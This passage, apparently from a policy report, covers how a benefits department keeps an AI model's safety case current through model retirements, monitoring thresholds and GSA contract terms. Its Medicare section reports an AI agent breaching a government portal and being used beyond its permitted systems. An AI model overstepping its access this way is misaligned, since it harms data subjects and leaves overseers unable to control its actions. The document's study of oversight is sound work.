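| New written instructions | The vendor limits answers to 60 words to suit phone screens | The claim that the assistant asks about household changes before it gives a date | The vendor |
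| New tool or data source | The search tool starts to cover the department's news pages, where old announcements stay online | The claim that the assistant quotes only current guidance | The vendor or the department's web team |
| New users | A refugee charity starts recommending the assistant | The test sample, which included few people with limited English | The department, if it looks at who is asking |
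| Incident elsewhere | Another public body finds that the same model invents appeal deadlines | The belief that the tests would have caught such a fault | The other public body |

The department is rarely the first to learn of these changes, so it depends on others to report them. Some changes also look harmless. For example, an engineer could regard the 60-word limit as a matter of style and never open the safety case.

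When an incident happens elsewhere, the department learns that one of its claims may have been false all along, even though the assistant has not changed.

### When the developer retires the model

Developers can retire models at fairly short notice. In a recent example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, 61 days later, and recommended Claude Sonnet 5.5 instead. Suppose the benefits assistant's developer gives the same notice on 1 June 2027, for retirement on 1 August. The top claim covers only release 3.2, which includes the model version, so it lapses when the vendor switches models, though parts of the case below it remain valid.

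| Part of the case | After the switch | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff keep the guidance pages current | Survives | None |
| Telephone advisers mislead one caller in 200 | Survives | None, unless the advisers or their work have changed |
| The assistant cannot change anyone's record | Survives if the new release still has no password for the claims database | An engineer checks the settings |
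| The date-checking program stops wrong dates | Partly survives | The vendor tests the program with the new model |
| The assistant finds the right passage or hands over to an adviser | Lapses | The vendor repeats the search and handover tests |
| It asks about circumstances that change the answer | Lapses | The vendor tests every circumstance on the welfare lawyer's list |
| It misleads people on no more than one deadline question in 1,000 | Lapses | Officers mark about 3,000 answers to new questions and find none misleading |

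The date-checking program needs testing even though nobody has changed it. If the old model wrote "by 14 May" and the new one writes "within a month of the day he moved in", the program has no date to check.

Marking 3,000 answers at two minutes each takes 100 hours, or 15 working days for two officers who can spare seven hours a day between them. If the vendor passes on the developer's notice after five working days, the department has 38 working days left before the old model is withdrawn. If the first round fails, that is enough time for a repair and a second round on fresh questions. The two rounds of marking would take 30 days, leaving eight for the repair and everything else.

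The department can spot a bad replacement sooner by first testing it on questions whose answers officers have already marked. Where the new model gives the same advice as the old one and the rules have not changed, the old mark still applies. If the advice differs on 15% of 3,000 questions, officers have to read only 450 answers, which takes about two days. Because the vendor has seen these questions, a good result would not show that the new model meets the limit of one in 1,000. A bad result would save officers the 100 hours needed for the full test.

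The department should keep the test questions and marks in its own files. Zava notes that OpenAI had scheduled its tools for running such tests to shut down on 30 November too, so a customer could have lost its model and its testing system on the same day.

### Dynamic safety cases

Developers announce a date when they retire a model, but they can also alter a hosted model without telling anyone. Some researchers propose catching such changes with a dynamic safety case, which people and software keep revising while the system runs. *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) is an early proposal of this kind for the most capable AI models.

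They borrowed two methods from work on self-driving cars. A "safety performance indicator" links a claim to a measurable quantity, with a threshold that signals trouble. A "checkable safety argument" is written so that software can test whether it still matches the system. When a measurement crosses its threshold, the software flags the affected claims, and people decide whether to revise the case, restrict the system or switch it off. Lee and colleagues build on this proposal by linking claims to live measurements and to the records managers use to approve changes.

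For the benefits assistant, the obvious indicator is the rate of misleading answers. Suppose officers mark a random sample of 200 deadline answers a week, which takes just under seven hours. Even if the assistant exactly met its limit of one in 1,000, they would find at least one misleading answer in about 18% of weeks. Reopening the case each time would waste a lot of effort. If the threshold for reopening it were three misleading answers in four weeks, the chance of a false alarm in any four-week period would be about 5%.

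That threshold is slow to detect a real problem. If the rate jumped to five in 1,000, there would be about a one in four chance that no alarm had been raised after four weeks, and by then the assistant would have misled roughly 77 people.

The date-checking program can give a faster warning because it examines every answer. If it normally blocks three answers in 1,000 and a change to the model raises that to 12, blocked answers rise from about two a day to about seven. Staff would probably notice within days, and no claimant would have seen the blocked answers. But the program doesn't catch a real date taken from the wrong rule, so the officers still have to mark their sample.

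Each measurement needs a record of the release number, the model version, the vendor's instructions and the guidance pages in use at the time. If a claimant complains in October about an answer she got in July, the department can then find out which release produced it and who else asked the same question.

Cârlan and colleagues acknowledge that getting the original argument right matters most, particularly for severe risks. Monitoring does little good if nobody can act on it. According to the robot survey, human intervention gives limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to step in. Each threshold should therefore have a named person who can switch the assistant off that day without calling a meeting.

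Nobody appears to run a complete dynamic safety case for a language model. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated their approach on a template for cyberattack risks, and Lee and colleagues concede that the necessary tools do not yet exist at scale. Anthropic's regular risk reports and the Ministry of Defence's two-yearly reviews are periodic manual revisions. The department could still get much of the benefit from a spreadsheet, a weekly sample and an official who reads the results.

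### What the GSA clause gives the buyer

All of this depends on the vendor telling the department what has changed. The GSA clause contains several terms that a buyer could copy.

The contractor has seven calendar days to report certain changes. Will quotes the trigger as any "material change that materially increases" bias in the outputs. The trigger also covers changes that weaken safety guardrails or behavioural constraints, make the outputs less truthful or make the system perform worse. According to Zava, the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the department may hear about it only after it has happened, and the benefits assistant answers about 3,800 deadline questions in a week.

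The stricter March draft would have required advance notice of material changes, according to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*. The law firm PilieroMazza lists routine model updates and changes of provider among the events that required notice under the June draft. A department that wants to hear about every such change should say so in its own contract, because a vendor may honestly believe an update is an improvement.

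A separate 72-hour deadline applies to material violations of the clause, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The contractor only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure accuracy, so the assistant could mislead 300 claimants in a week without committing a violation that triggers the deadline.

Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to let the agency use the old and new models side by side for at least 30 calendar days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. The two benefits officers could mark only one full set of answers in 30 days (about 21 working days) and could not finish even one in 15. If another company controls the old model's retirement, as it does for the benefits assistant, the contractor only has to pass on the notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the new model as soon as it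 is available.

The strongest term is the right to suspend use, which Will quotes in full: "The Government retains the right to suspend use of the LLM at any time." In the June draft, a suspension would have lasted only until the contractor had satisfactorily dealt with performance problems. The department would not have to prove that a claim in the safety case was false before suspending use, but it would need somewhere to send the claimants. Answering 3,800 questions a week at six minutes each would take about 11 full-time advisers, so a department that had closed its telephone line would find the right hard to use.

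If the agency terminates for cause, the contractor may have to pay decommissioning costs, up to 25% of the value of the affected order. If the order was worth £400,000 and removing the assistant cost £180,000, the department could recover at most £100,000 and would have to pay at least £80,000 itself. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) explains that the March draft made the contractor liable for "reasonable decommissioning costs" after a failure to comply with the "Unbiased AI Principles". It is not clear that the contractor would have been liable if the system was unsafe but politically neutral.

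One term requires the contractor to permanently delete government data and custom developments, including search indexes and caches, when the contract ends, unless the agency directs otherwise in writing. This could work against a safety case, because a claimant may discover a wrong answer months later, when the department might be unable to find out how it happened. The department should copy the test records and version history before it asks for the deletion.

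### What the clause lacks

None of these terms requires the vendor to maintain a safety argument. A vendor could report that it had replaced the model and that one test score had fallen by 2%, without addressing whether the assistant still misled fewer than one person in 1,000. The vendor must report changes it has identified but does not have to look for them, so a company that stopped testing would have less to report than a careful competitor.

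The department could fill the gap with a term like this:

> The vendor will give ten working days' notice before it changes the model, written instructions, connected tools or searchable pages. The notice will list each claim in the safety case that the change affects, with the new evidence for that claim. The vendor may put the changed release into public use only after the department's named official has accepted the revised case. If the vendor learns from any source that a claim may be false, it will tell the official within 72 hours.

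A vendor would object that this could delay repairs. If the assistant is giving out last year's deadline, claimants should not have to wait ten days for the correction. The contract therefore needs an exception for urgent fixes, with same-day notice and a review afterwards. It could also exempt listed changes that affect no claim in the safety case, such as changing a button's colour.

The vendor also cannot promise notice of changes that its developer keeps secret, but it can choose a developer that offers fixed model versions and agree to pass on whatever it learns. The GSA clause covers subcontractors only if they handle government data. Bruce Andrews of the chipmaker Nvidia had argued in the summer that obligations "should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The clause therefore covers a developer that hosts the assistant's model, because it receives claimants' questions. It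 probably does not cover a developer whose model the integrator downloaded and runs itself, although that developer's discovery of a fault could matter just as much.

The best time to negotiate these terms is before signing. *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275* (Koses, 2026) allows contracting officers to add new GSA terms to an existing contract "with appropriate consideration", so the government must give the contractor something in return.

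### The Medicare breach

A notice term can cover incidents like a 2026 breach in Australia. In June, an OpenAI agent breached a government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

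The delay was at least two months. A notice term could have helped only if a government contract covered the agent, and it is unclear whether one did. Under a contract with GSA's terms, OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the breach if it was a material violation of the clause. The seven-day rule would have applied only if a change to the model had caused the breach.

Without a contract, Australia would have had no such right. Data protection laws usually require the organisation that holds the data to report a breach, but it cannot report one it has not noticed. Only a general legal duty on AI developers to tell the victims would cover that situation.

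The incident mattered to OpenAI's customers too. Suppose another government was using the same kind of agent under a safety case that claimed it would use only the systems it had permission to use. The breach would be strong evidence against that claim, but the government could have kept relying on the claim all summer. The GSA deadlines concern changes to the contractor's system and violations of the clause, so they may not cover harm that the same model does to somebody else. The words "from any source" in the suggested term are meant to cover such harm, but they would help only if the vendor had heard about the incident, and an integrator might not have.

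### Making a vendor answer for its case

The benefits vendor might test carefully and still submit a safety case that turns out to be wrong, because it missed a fault that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The department needs different remedies for an honest mistake like this, a case that the vendor let go out of date, and a deliberate falsehood.

The contract matters most when the vendor has made an honest mistake. A court may not treat a failed prediction, such as "The assistant will mislead no more than one person in 1,000", as a false statement. The department should therefore make the top claim a term of the contract, with an agreed way to measure it and a stated consequence for missing it, so that the department does not have to prove what the vendor knew.

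The evidence in a safety case can stop applying while the vendor is still sending invoices. The department can make an up-to-date case a condition of payment, and ask the vendor to attach to each invoice a one-page statement of the release number, the model version, the date of the last tests and any unanswered doubts. US agencies would need to word this carefully, because Koses's memorandum bars GSA's acquisition regulation from requiring a contractor to certify anything unless a federal statute on certifications allows it.

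A vendor that deliberately makes false statements is subject to laws that apply whatever the contract contains. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim for payment, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The vendor could be liable if it reported that officers had found no misleading answers among 3,000, but left out 140 questions because it knew the assistant had failed some of them. In England and Wales, the Misrepresentation Act 1967 allows damages for a false statement that led the buyer to sign, unless the vendor proves that it reasonably believed the statement. The Act would not cover a statement that was true at signing and became false later.

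The falsehood must also be material to the government's decision to pay, as the US Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). If an agency knows that a contractor has broken a requirement and pays anyway, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An official who receives notice in June that the tests no longer apply, but keeps approving invoices until December, may therefore weaken the government's case against the contractor.

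A vendor can lose more than one contract, because the government can bar it from further work (debarment). GSA staff must refer possible fraud to the agency's inspector general, and serious contract improprieties to the official who decides on debarment. Poor performance that continues over time or affects several contracts can also lead to debarment. The company has 30 days to respond to a proposed debarment.

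Harsh penalties could make vendors less candid, because a written list of doubts is useful evidence for anyone who later sues. The June draft of the GSA clause gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell. The department could offer similar protection to vendors that report faults promptly, but not to those that knowingly fail to report them.
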